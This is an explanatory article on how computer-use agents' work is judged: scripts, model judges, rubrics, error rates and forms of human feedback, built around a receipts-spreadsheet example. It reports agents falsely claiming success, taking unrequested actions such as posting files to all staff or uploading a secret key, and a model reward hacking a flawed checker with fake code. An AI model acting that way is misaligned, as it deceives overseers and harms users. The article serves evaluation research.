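# Judging AI agents' computer work from text, images and user actions

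## What an agent leaves behind and who can judge it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer. A user types an instruction, and the agent looks at the screen, clicks, types or runs code, then looks again, repeating this until it stops. People now use agents to fill in forms, build spreadsheets, write code and make websites. After each attempt, someone has to decide whether the agent did the work properly. Developers use these decisions to report how good an agent is and to train the next version.

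Judging an agent's work is hard partly because nobody sees everything. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the state of the computer, which includes every running process, open or hidden, from the observation the agent receives, which may be a single screenshot of the program in front. The agent chooses each action based on the instruction and what it can observe. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, made up of the instruction, the screenshots and the actions. Anyone who judges the work from the trajectory alone has the same partial view of the machine as the agent.

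### The March receipts

Suppose an office worker tells an agent to total the March receipts by department in a spreadsheet and send it only to the finance manager. The agent totals the receipts correctly and sends the spreadsheet to the finance manager, but it also posts the file in a channel that the whole staff reads. The post is a side effect, which is something an agent does that nobody asked for and that matters to the user.

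An agent's attempt at a task leaves behind the instruction, a log of actions, a series of screenshots, the finished file and a closing message, such as "I have sent the March totals to the finance manager." These records differ in what they can prove. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that an action log records an attempted edit, while reading the file can show whether the edit lasted. A screenshot can show new text in a document that the agent never saved. Many log entries give only screen coordinates, so a reader may need the matching screenshot to tell which button the agent clicked.

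The closing message is the weakest of the five because it is only a claim. Sun and colleagues use such claims to decide what else to check, but never count a requirement as met on a claim alone. *EVIDENT* (2026) similarly disregards the agent's written thoughts unless the same information is visible on the screen. In an earlier case described in *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The model checking its work repeated the claim and passed the attempt.

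### Text, images and user actions

Evidence about an agent's work comes from text, images and user actions. The text is what people write about the work and what the agent writes in its log and closing message. The images are screenshots or a recording of the screen. The user actions are what people do afterwards, which may be to keep the result, edit it, undo it or give the same instruction again.

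Feedback also differs by intent. Explicit feedback is judgement that a person gives on purpose, such as a rating, a comparison of two attempts or a comment. Implicit feedback is judgement that someone else infers from a person's behaviour, such as deleting the post from the staff channel. Clicking a thumbs-up button is explicit because the person means it as a verdict. One attempt can receive both kinds, and they can conflict, as when the finance manager gives the spreadsheet five stars while the office worker takes the post down.

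| Signal | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Would it catch the staff-wide post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from people | Whether the result met the need, and why not | Anything the writer never saw | Yes, if someone who saw the post comments; no, if only the finance manager does |
| Text from the agent | What the agent tried to do and what it claims | Whether the attempt worked or the claim is true | Yes, if the log names the channel; the closing message may leave it out |
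| Images | What appeared on the screen, and in what order | Unsaved or hidden changes, and anything between frames | Yes, if the judge looks at the right frame |
| User actions | Whether people kept, changed or undid the work | Why they did so | Yes, if someone deletes the post; no, if nobody notices it |

The finished file is correct, so it doesn't show that the agent sent it to the wrong people. The screenshots probably offer the best chance of catching this mistake, since the agent had to open the staff channel to post there. But the screenshot that reveals it comes from somewhere in the middle of the attempt, and the last one may show only a tidy spreadsheet.

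*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on screen recordings that people had made, with a median length of 121 steps. One 195-step recording included publishing changelog content that the instruction had not requested. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, marked it as a pass, but the reference label was "Bad Side Effect", the category for attempts that reach the intended goal but cause harm, risk or unwanted consequences.

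Sometimes the recording never shows the state that decides the outcome. A second work named *VeriCUA* (2026), on training models to check agents' work, examines 33 such desktop cases. Someone could still find the missing evidence by going back to the computer and opening the right window.

### The result and the steps

How well an agent carried out the steps is a separate question from whether the user got what they asked for. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that finds the right product and then meets a login page it has no password for. The agent earns full credit for its steps, even though the user has no product in the cart.

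The receipts task fails in the opposite way, because nearly every step is good but one spoils the result. If the attempt took 121 steps and only the posting step was bad, more than 99% of the steps were correct, even though the attempt sent the company's receipts to everyone. Sager and colleagues warn that a single error in a long trajectory can have serious consequences but barely change a step-by-step measure. They recommend reporting success on the whole task first.

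Step judgements still carry information that a verdict on the result lacks. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025) counts a step as correct if it raises the probability that the attempt will succeed, and incorrect if it lowers it. Its annotators marked bad steps inside successful attempts and good steps inside failed ones. These labels show a developer where an attempt went wrong, provided that people agree on what counts as success. They do not fully agree about side effects. *CUARewardBench* treats harmful unrequested changes as grounds for failing the attempt, whereas the annotators for *AgentRewardBench* answered a separate question about side effects, so they could mark the receipts attempt as successful and still record its side effects.

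### People, scripts and models

A person can judge all of this and notice things nobody thought to list beforehand, but doing so is slow. For *AgentHorizon*, reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 mismatched pairs of instructions and recordings, or 15 minutes per pair.

A script is a short program that inspects the computer after the agent has finished, for example by reading a cell in a spreadsheet or a record in a database. It is fast and gives the same answer every time. But someone has to write one for each task, and it accepts only the outcomes its writer foresaw. Lù and colleagues describe a script that required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence naming that park. A script for the receipts task would very likely check the totals and the message to the finance manager, but it would check the staff channel only if its writer had foreseen that mistake.

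The remaining option is a judge, a model that decides from the evidence whether an agent's work succeeded. Some papers call it a verifier, an evaluator or a reward model. A judge needs no new program for each task and can accept a correct answer in an unexpected form. It can also be wrong in ways a script cannot, for instance by accepting an agent's false claim of success.

Benchmarks first judged agents with scripts. WebArena, a 2023 benchmark that imitates real kinds of website, paired each of its 812 instructions with a handwritten test, and *OSWorld* (2024) included a custom checking script for each of its 369 desktop tasks. The first model judges of agents' computer work arrived in 2024. *WebVoyager* (2024) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, the task, the agent's response and the last few screenshots. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement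 of Digital Agents*, mostly used the instruction, the actions and the final screenshot, and their judges agreed with the reference verdicts in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. In 2025 researchers turned to checking the judges. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) traced many of the WebVoyager judge's wrong passes to false statements in the agents' final responses, and both *AgentRewardBench* and *CUARewardBench* compared judges with human labels. The judges introduced in 2026 search more thoroughly for evidence. Rosset and colleagues score every screenshot for its relevance to each requirement of the task, and Sun and colleagues let the judge open files and query databases on the machine after the agent has stopped.

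### Passing bad work and failing good work

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a failed attempt that the judge passes, as would happen if it passed the receipts attempt, assuming that the staff-wide post makes that attempt a failure. A false negative is a successful attempt that the judge fails, for example because the departments appear in an unexpected order. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the judge passes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it fails.

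For measurement, the two mistakes pull the reported success rate in opposite directions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation, which in terms of the two error rates reads:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10% as an illustration. With a judge that has these error rates, an agent that truly succeeds on 20% of tasks appears to succeed on 42%, while one that truly succeeds on 80% appears to succeed on 78%. The real gap of 60 points shrinks to 36. False positives matter more for weaker agents because there are more failures to pass by mistake.

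The bias is correctable if both error rates are known. Rearranging the equation gives:

true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the two rates from a sample that people have labelled. The weak point is the assumption that a judge errs equally often on every agent. On WebArena tasks in *AgentRewardBench*, experts found that an agent built on GPT-4o succeeded 42.3% of the time and one built on Qwen2.5-VL 33.3%. A GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, and the official scripts at 25.6% and 29.5%. The judge was too generous and the scripts too strict, and both put the two agents in the wrong order. (Each agent attempted at most a hundred of these tasks, so chance may have played a part.)

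When a judge is used to select training data, its false positives do more harm than its false negatives. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. In its simplest form, the developer collects many attempts, keeps those the judge passes, and trains the agent to imitate them. Pan and colleagues did this for iPhone tasks and reported a relative improvement of about 75%. A false negative discards a good example, which the agent can replace by making more attempts, but a false positive adds a failed attempt to the training set. If an agent succeeds on 20 attempts in 100, a judge that passes 30% of failures and rejects 10% of successes will pass 18 good attempts and 24 bad ones, so more than half of the training set would be failures. This is why Lù and colleagues compare judges chiefly by precision, the share of passed attempts that deserved to pass.

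Reinforcement learning uses the verdict more directly, as a reward. The agent tries the same task several times, the judge gives each attempt a number, and training makes the attempts with above-average numbers more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, finds that random errors in the reward mostly slow learning. They multiply the signal by 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate, the same factor that shrank the gap between the two agents above. False positives that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous.

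Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained a model on arithmetic problems using a checker that was correct except for one deliberate flaw. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and learned almost as well but took longer. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the model began writing fake code with made-up output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the work better.

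Arithmetic is very different from office work, but a judge that checks only the totals has the same kind of systematic flaw, since it never checks who received the file. Such a judge gives no extra reward for posting the file to the whole staff, so training need not encourage this, but it would never discourage it either. If the agents that post widely also happened to get their totals right more often, the habit would spread.

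## Defining success before looking at the work

Before anyone can judge the receipts attempt, someone has to decide what counts as doing the task properly. They can write this as a script or as a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one task, each worth a set number of points. A judge then applies the rubric to the evidence. Scripts suit requirements that a program can look up, such as the value in a cell, while rubrics suit those that need judgement, such as whether a summary is clear enough to send to a manager. Many office tasks have both kinds of requirement.

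### Building and testing a script

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent to write checking scripts for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, the coding agent first lists everything that a program can inspect, such as documents, settings and history. It then chooses the most reliable way to read each item, such as a browser's debugging interface, an internal database or the saved file. Finally, it writes short commands that look up a value or compare it with an expected one. Each task uses about seven such checks, and the score is the share that pass. In a task about sales commissions, for instance, the checks include whether cell D2 contains an IF formula and whether the formula gives the right rate.

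The commands need testing, because a faulty one can mark good work as bad every time it runs. The coding agent first ran them on the real applications, using cases that should pass and cases that should fail. Then a strong agent attempted about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system saved the computer's final state after each attempt. A model judge and the script each graded that state. When they disagreed because the script was wrong, the system rewrote and reran the script without changing the task or the expected result. The judge and the script disagreed on at least one criterion in 159 of 450 trial runs. The script was at fault in 76 cases, and the system repaired 68 of them.

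One script error involved darktable, a program for managing photographs. The agent had correctly tagged three pictures, but the script relied on an outdated database layout and looked for the tag's definition in the wrong file. When the lookup failed, the script marked four of the ten criteria as unmet.

Wei and colleagues had people judge 120 finished attempts. The repairs raised the scripts' agreement with these people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The final scripts matched the human verdict on 113 attempts, against 95 for a model judge that used the same checklist but worked from screenshots and the agent's log. Some decisive details are almost too small to see in a screenshot, such as two words typed into one cell when they belong in two adjacent cells. But the comparison favours scripts, since the researchers had left out 17 tasks with requirements that a script could not fully check. Whether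 an arrow in a diagram joins the right boxes is one such requirement. The repair method also starts from disagreements, so it cannot find a mistake that the script and the judge both make.

### Tasks with more than one right answer

A script can read the computer's state perfectly and still test for something other than what the user wanted. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the 361 tasks of OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10%. One task is to find rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but its script also requires a time of 12 PM on both days, which isn't in the instruction. Another is to zoom out a little because the cells of a spreadsheet are too big. Its script accepts any smaller zoom level, so an agent could shrink the sheet to an impractical 10% and pass.

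*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor benchmark, has 108 longer tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. It checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no fixed order, so agents can reach the same result in different ways. Its developers looked for checks that rejected correct work or accepted incorrect work. They had two people complete every task and several agents attempt it, and they searched for ways to earn points without doing what the user had asked. For example, if a task asked for the shortest walking route, a script that checked only the waypoints could give credit for a driving route.

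When a script rejected acceptable answers, the developers loosened the check if the range of valid answers was limited. Otherwise they tightened the instruction or removed the task. This makes a benchmark more reliable but less like office work, where instructions are often loose. *OSWorld 2.0* uses a model with a yes-or-no checklist to judge some requirements that a script cannot, such as whether an email suits its context. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score.

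Even so, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Graders?*, found faults in two of its tasks. In one, the agent has to read emails, pick out an approval letter from among decoys and compile a checklist across ten files. The grading script compares the output once with a reference file and awards 0 or 1. A leading model scored 0 while two weaker ones scored 1. In the other task, an agent that schedules the right meeting with slightly different timing gets 0, the same score as an agent that never tried.

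### One wrong number in 38 documents

Shi and colleagues also tested scripts made by their own company, Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Coding models had generated 603 scripts, all of which passed a standard sanity check by giving full marks to the reference answer. The researchers then took the finished documents for 38 office tasks, in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and changed the most important number in each, the kind of error that makes a document worthless to its reader.

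None of the 38 scripts failed the altered document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 deducted the points for the affected item, but this lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

The 25 scripts were missing a check, which someone could add. The 13 had the check, but averaging diluted it, just as one harmful step barely lowers a step-by-step score. Shi and colleagues recommend a hard gate, a requirement that fails the whole piece of work if unmet, regardless of the agent's other scores. They also recommend deliberately damaging a correct answer before using any script, to confirm that the score drops.

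Because models generated these scripts, the result is weak evidence of how often handwritten ones fail. It does show that a perfect score on the reference answer proves little. In the same study, Scale's scripts agreed with its judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge passed. This figure is weaker than it looks, because a script that passed everything would have agreed on 100% of them.

The judges also made mistakes. When the researchers gave Scale's judge three identical copies of one output, it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. It gave a financial memo known to be perfect only 0.5. The text-extraction software had left out the memo's charts, yet the judge marked the chart items as correct while noting that it could not verify them. Adding a model that could read the charts raised the score to 0.98.

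Scale starts from a rubric written by people, turns every item that a program can check accurately into a script, and leaves the rest to a judge. For the receipts task, scripts would check the departmental totals and the list of recipients, and a judge would assess whether the spreadsheet is easy to read.

### Writing a rubric

Rubrics vary in length. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MYPCBENCH*, used 3 to 13 criteria for each of 184 personal-assistant tasks, such as paying back a friend. A coding agent drafted the criteria, and at least two of the researchers reviewed each task to confirm that every criterion could be checked from a screenshot. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, studied expert-written rubrics for 24 investment-banking tasks, with 67 to 128 criteria per task. About a fifth of the criteria mainly require the judge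 to recalculate a figure from its inputs, and about a sixth concern visual presentation, such as fonts, layout and branding.

Rosset and colleagues have a model write a rubric for each web task. They informally estimate that better rubrics alone accounted for about half of the improvement in their judge's agreement with people. They developed their rules for writing rubrics by studying flawed ones.

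The most basic rule is to write the rubric from the instruction alone. In early versions, a model wrote the criteria and scored the attempt in one step, and it tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met. The model now writes the whole rubric before it sees any of the attempt.

Each criterion must also correspond to something the task needs. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on the ticketing site Eventbrite, and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An older rubric also included criteria for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the music. Under that rubric, the attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three invented criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

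Criteria should be independent, so that an agent loses points only once for each mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the person with the longest last name across two boy bands and report that person's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for choosing the wrong person but not for reporting his net worth, because that step was reasonable given its earlier choice. The outcome score accounts separately for the wrong answer the user received.

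Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and the rubric marks these as conditional in advance so that an agent doesn't lose points when they don't apply. One user wanted the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi on given dates, or a statement that no such flights were available. The rubric offered 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed and 4 for the seat price. Flights did exist, and the agent earned 2, 7 and 1, or 10 out of 13. If there had been none, the seat price would not have counted and the maximum would have been 9.

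### Scoring the receipts attempt

The process score measures how well the agent carried out the steps, from 0 to 1:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria ÷ points available on applicable criteria

The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the user got what they asked for. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume this user cares about the main purpose and would forgive small inaccuracies, such as rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested purchase or an invented fact.

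The table applies a simple rubric to two attempts at the receipts task. One is the attempt in which the agent posted the spreadsheet to the whole staff. In the other, the agent prepares the spreadsheet correctly, but the email program asks for a password the agent doesn't have, so the agent stops and tells the office worker.

| Criterion | Points available | Posted to all staff | Stopped by a login page |
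|---|---|---|---|
| Find the March receipts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total them correctly by department | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Send the file to the finance manager and nobody else | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Process score** | 8 | 7/8 = 0.875 | 8/8 = 1 |
| **Outcome score** | | Fail | Fail |

The agent that met the login page keeps its full process score because it could not have avoided the failure. Rosset and colleagues treat sold-out products, closed businesses and broken websites the same way. They deduct points for mistakes the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, ignoring a useful filter, giving up after one try or claiming success without evidence. A blocked agent must also report the obstacle clearly to get full credit. Silently swapping an unavailable item for a similar one counts as an error. If the agent gets around the obstacle and delivers the right result, it also passes on outcome.

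An attempt can therefore have a high process score even if nobody should imitate it. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes-or-no result. The attempt that sent the company's receipts to everyone scored 0.875, so it would pass. A developer who selected training examples by process score alone would keep it.

This attempt fails on the outcome score, but so does the one that stopped at the login page. That agent left the finance manager waiting for a spreadsheet, while this one disclosed financial records to the whole staff. Recording side effects separately preserves that difference.

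Side effects also need their own check because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. Without the word "only" in the instruction, the receipts rubric would not have covered the staff-wide post. Rosset and colleagues therefore search each attempt for unrequested actions with lasting effects, and add a criterion for any that the rubric has not already penalised. This is a deliberate exception to fixing the rubric beforehand. In one case, a user asked an agent to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart. The process deduction depends on how serious the side effect is, but the outcome almost always becomes a fail.

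*OSWorld 2.0* checks for side effects in some tasks, and these checks exposed cases such as an agent uploading a software project that still contained a secret access key.

Partial credit can also make agents look closer to finishing their work than they are. On the personal-assistant tasks that Jang and colleagues designed, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.8% of the available credit but met every criterion in only 55.4% of tasks. In the June 2026 tests on *OSWorld 2.0*, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 54.8% of the available credit and fully completed 20.6% of tasks. Partial scores help show where agents go wrong, but someone who needs a finished expense claim will care more about the share of tasks fully completed.

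### When users disagree about what is done

Users differ about what counts as done, so a verdict based on "a reasonable user" may not match any actual user's view. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge this problem, asking, for example, whether an agent may book a restaurant through OpenTable when the user named a rival service, Resy. One user might only want the table, while another might have a credit to spend on Resy.

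Their own annotators often disagreed. Pairs of people independently judged 103 web attempts and agreed on the outcome in 79.6% of cases and on the process in 72.8%. After they saw the judge's verdict and reasoning, agreement on the outcome rose only to 82.5%, and agreement on the process did not change. If the disagreements had mostly come from evidence that one person had missed, seeing the judge's reasoning should have raised agreement more.

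Different guidelines can also change verdicts. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues applied their outcome rules to 30 attempts that the annotators for *AgentRewardBench* had marked as successful, and rejected 8.

Ambiguous instructions make success harder to define. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about one that asked the agent to align "the first textbox" on several slides. One thought it more clearly meant aligning the text inside the box, while the other thought it could also mean moving the box. People who knew the usual conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to find such instructions hopelessly ambiguous. This suggests that a rubric for specialist work needs a writer who knows the field.

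Narrower questions seem to help evaluators agree. Two investment bankers, working separately, agreed on 92.1% of the 2,464 criteria that Dücker and colleagues studied. Because the tasks and annotators were also different, we can't tell how much of the improvement over 79.6% comes from the narrower questions. The bankers still disagreed on about eight criteria per task, which a senior reviewer had to settle. Two people who agree on every criterion may also disagree about how much each should count.

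The rule against unstated requirements protects agents from being graded on demands that a model made up, but it also leaves out real preferences that the user never thought to mention. Suppose the finance manager always wants the departments in the order used by the accounting system. A spreadsheet that lists them alphabetically would get full marks under a rubric written from the instruction alone, and the manager would have to rearrange it.

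An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by asking. Rosset and colleagues count it a success when an agent asks for essential information missing from the instruction, and *OSWorld 2.0* provides a simulated user who can answer such questions. But neither the agent nor the rubric's writer will ask about a preference they don't suspect. The finance manager may think to mention the order of the departments only after seeing them in the wrong order.

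## Asking people for ratings, comparisons and comments

One way to learn about preferences like this is to ask people after they have seen the work. Their answers can range from a single click to a corrected copy of the file.

| Form of feedback | What the finance manager might give | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Thumbs down | Whether the manager was satisfied | What was wrong, and how badly |
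| Star rating | Three stars out of five | Roughly how satisfied the manager was | What cost the other two stars |
| Side-by-side comparison | "The second spreadsheet is better" | Which of two attempts the manager prefers | Whether either is good enough |
| Free comment | "The totals are right, but the order is odd" | Some of what was good or bad | Often, how to fix it |
| Written correction | The departments in the right order | What the result should have been | Why, and whether the same applies next time |

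Clicking is equally quick in the first three rows, but a comparison requires the manager to look at two spreadsheets. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers often choose comparisons anyway, because they assume people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score one.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* uses a cake tasting to show what information a score leaves out. The taster likes the shavings and the ganache, wants far more cherries, and writes down "4/5". The baker learns only that this cake did better than one that scored 3. The post argues that written reasons take little extra effort, since the taster has already worked them out.

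### What detailed feedback costs

In *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs*, Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026) compared four ways for people to give feedback on one-sentence descriptions of short video clips. Half of the descriptions contained errors. The 136 participants, whose median age was 20, watched the clips and checked the descriptions. Each used only one method: answering yes or no, marking the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. They had 30 minutes to review up to 100 clips.

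Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by marking words. Replacing words and writing freely took longest, with no significant difference between them overall. The researchers also scored each response's quality as the share of the description's parts, such as the person, action and object, that the participant handled correctly. Free text had the highest average score, though the scoring favoured it somewhat by giving extra credit for accurate added details.

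Free-text feedback was better at first, but in the last quarter of the session its quality fell below that of marking or replacing words. People also spent less time on each response by then, and may have been tired or bored. This suggests using free comments for short reviews and more structured corrections for long ones.

The researchers then trained two video models to decide whether a description was accurate, using each kind of feedback.

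| Feedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Video accuracy | Video-LLaVA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words marked | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

These figures come from only 10 test clips. The models received the person's feedback along with the description, so a "no" nearly revealed the answer. The experiment shows how well a model can use feedback on a piece of work, but it gives little evidence of whether the model can judge new work without feedback. Still, yes-or-no answers worked well given how little time they took.

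Shahriari and colleagues also used a language model to turn the shorter feedback into full sentences, to try to get the benefits of free text with less human effort. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when the feedback was word replacements, but cut accuracy from 65% to 26% when it was yes-or-no answers, because the language model had to guess what was wrong and often guessed badly.

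For visual work, people may find it easier to show a correction than to write one. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), Wu, Swearngin and colleagues asked 21 professional designers at a large technology company to give feedback on AI-generated web pages. The designers ranked pairs of pages, wrote comments, sketched on screenshots or edited the designs directly. Models trained on the sketches and edits produced better designs than those trained on the rankings. People also disagreed less about the before-and-after pairs made from sketches and edits than about the ranked pairs. The researchers suspect that ranking often forced designers to choose between two flawed pages with different strengths.

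### Comparing two agents on the same task

*Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons by users to rank 12 agents. A user chooses Windows or Ubuntu, sets up the desktop and writes a task. Two anonymous agents then attempt it on identical cloud computers. The user watches both recordings side by side, picks the better agent or declares a tie, and marks whether each one did the task correctly. The site reveals which agents they were only after the vote. After filtering, 2,201 votes remained.

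They turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a single number for its strength. If agents A and B have strengths a and b, then:

probability that A beats B = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Suppose users compare A and B 100 times, and A wins 60, B wins 10 and 30 are ties. Counting each tie as half a win for each agent gives A 75 wins and B 25. For the formula to give A a 75% chance of winning, eᵃ must be three times eᵇ, so a − b is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to both strengths leaves it unchanged.

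The leaderboard converts strengths to the Elo scale, familiar from chess:

Elo score = 1000 + 400 × log₁₀(e^strength)

A's lead over B is therefore 400 × log₁₀(3), or about 191 points. On the actual leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4 had 1167 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 1023. That 144-point gap implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would win about 70% of the time. With many agents, the model fits all the strengths to all the votes at once, so it can rank two agents that were never compared directly by using their results against others.

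A single score for each option cannot represent every pattern of votes. If users prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores fits all three results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses the information lost when developers reduce such cycles to scores.

A ranking also doesn't show whether any of the agents is good enough. About a third of the votes were ties, and the formula treats a tie between two excellent attempts the same as a tie between two failures. Claude Sonnet 4 came first, but when users were asked separately about correctness, they marked only 52.0% of its attempts as correct.

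Correctness was also the strongest predictor of which agent users preferred. When both agents were correct, neither speed nor the number of steps had a consistent effect. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. Users tended to dislike agents that repeated the same action. They sometimes preferred an agent that failed but made progress and tried to fix its mistakes.

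These are correlations, so they don't prove that an agent would win more votes by asking a question. They suggest that votes reflect both the result and how the agent worked, which Rosset and colleagues score separately. When three people independently labelled 100 attempts, they agreed somewhat more on correctness (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78) than on preference (0.72) or safety (0.68). An alpha of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

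### Why comments are often vague

A comment can separate the result from the steps, but people often write something like "wrong" or "improve the flow". Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 users of AI chatbots to find out why, and identified four barriers:

- **Common ground:** The chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user starts again instead of explaining what went wrong.
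- **Verifiability:** Checking the output takes effort, so users skim it and may miss errors they could have reported.
- **Communication:** Users know what they want but can't put it into words, and the chatbot doesn't ask.
- **Informativeness:** Users give too little detail, often because trying the same request again is easier.

The researchers then built a chat interface, FeedbackGPT, to lower these barriers. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, or open a side conversation in which the model asked clarifying questions. The interface also suggested improvements to comments before users sent them, and could show two versions of the output side by side. Twenty people completed one writing task with FeedbackGPT and another with ordinary ChatGPT.

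With FeedbackGPT, the share of feedback messages that specified what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the goal rose from 32% to 58%. The average message grew from 242 to 585 characters. But the share that the researchers judged clear and unambiguous rose only from 78% to 85%, which could be due to chance. People still wrote unclear messages such as "Need one more version".

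Better feedback also took more effort, and participants did not rate the finished writing significantly higher. They had all the features at once, so the study can't show which helped most. In interviews, they credited the attached comments and clarifying questions. For the receipts spreadsheet, a developer could let the finance manager click on a column, then ask them what should change there and what should stay the same. The developer would probably learn more this way than from an empty "Comments" box.

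### Turning comments into measures

Even specific comments are hard to use in bulk, because people describe the same problem in different words. In *AutoLibra*, Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026) use language models to turn comments into measures that a judge can apply to new attempts. They asked their own annotators to name particular good or bad behaviours and avoid general praise. Each comment took less than five minutes, including reviewing the attempt.

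The method has three main steps:

1. **Tie each point to a behaviour.** A model splits the comment into separate points and finds the part of the attempt that each one describes. If someone writes "the totals are right, but why did the whole staff get this?", the model links the praise to the calculation and the complaint to the post in the staff channel.
2. **Group similar behaviours.** A model puts related points together, whether positive or negative. One group of web tasks included an agent that chose an iPhone 16 when the task concerned the iPhone 14 and 15, and another that failed to sort climbing gear by price. Both had used the wrong menus or buttons.
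3. **Write a definition.** Each group becomes a measure with a description and examples of good and bad behaviour. The iPhone and climbing-gear group became "Element Interaction Accuracy". A judge then marks each new attempt as good, bad or not applicable on every measure.

A rubric covers one task, whereas these measures can apply to many. To choose a set of measures, Zhu and colleagues compare the judge's findings with people's comments:

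coverage = points in people's comments that match a finding ÷ all points in people's comments

redundancy = findings that match no point in people's comments ÷ all findings

In one recipe search, people made two points about the agent, and the judge reported four findings. Only one point matched a finding, so coverage was 50% (one of two points) and redundancy was 75% (three of four findings). The researchers generate many sets of measures and keep the one with the lowest redundancy among those with nearly the highest coverage. The best coverage was 88% on two sets of web tasks and 60% on a set of simulated social conversations. Removing the examples from the definitions lowered coverage by up to 30% on one set of tasks.

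People who checked samples of the models' work fully agreed with 95% of the links between comments and behaviours, 92% of the judge's ratings and 90% of the matches between findings and comments. They did not check the grouping directly, because sorting more than 400 points would have taken too long.

However, low redundancy can be misleading. If the judge notices the staff-wide post but the person commenting does not, the finding counts as redundant. Choosing measures for low redundancy could therefore remove the ones that catch what people miss.

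### Making one correction last

Measures built from many people's comments are unlikely to include one finance manager's preferred order of departments. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead turns one person's correction into a rule for future tasks.

Suppose the manager writes, "Always list departments in the accounting system's order." A language model classifies this as either a lasting requirement or a request for the current task only. If it is lasting, the model records what the agent should do, where the rule applies and any exceptions. It also compares the new rule with existing ones, so that if the manager has changed their mind, the new rule replaces the old one.

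Next, the system tries to write a check for the rule, either a short program or, if the rule needs interpretation, criteria for a judge. To test the check, it generates examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended answers, and the system uses the check only if the labels and the check's results all match. If no check passes, a clear rule remains as written guidance, while an ambiguous one stays inactive. In later tasks, the agent receives the relevant rules, and the system can prompt it to revise work that breaks them.

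The checks matter because an agent can be given a rule and still not follow it. Zhou and colleagues built 29 tests from one person's past corrections to coding agents and ran them on six models. With no reminder, the agents followed 31.6% of the preferences. A memory system that retrieved past corrections raised this to 42.5%, and supplying the relevant written rules raised it to 54.0%. With rules that included explicit conditions and checks, it reached 70.1%.

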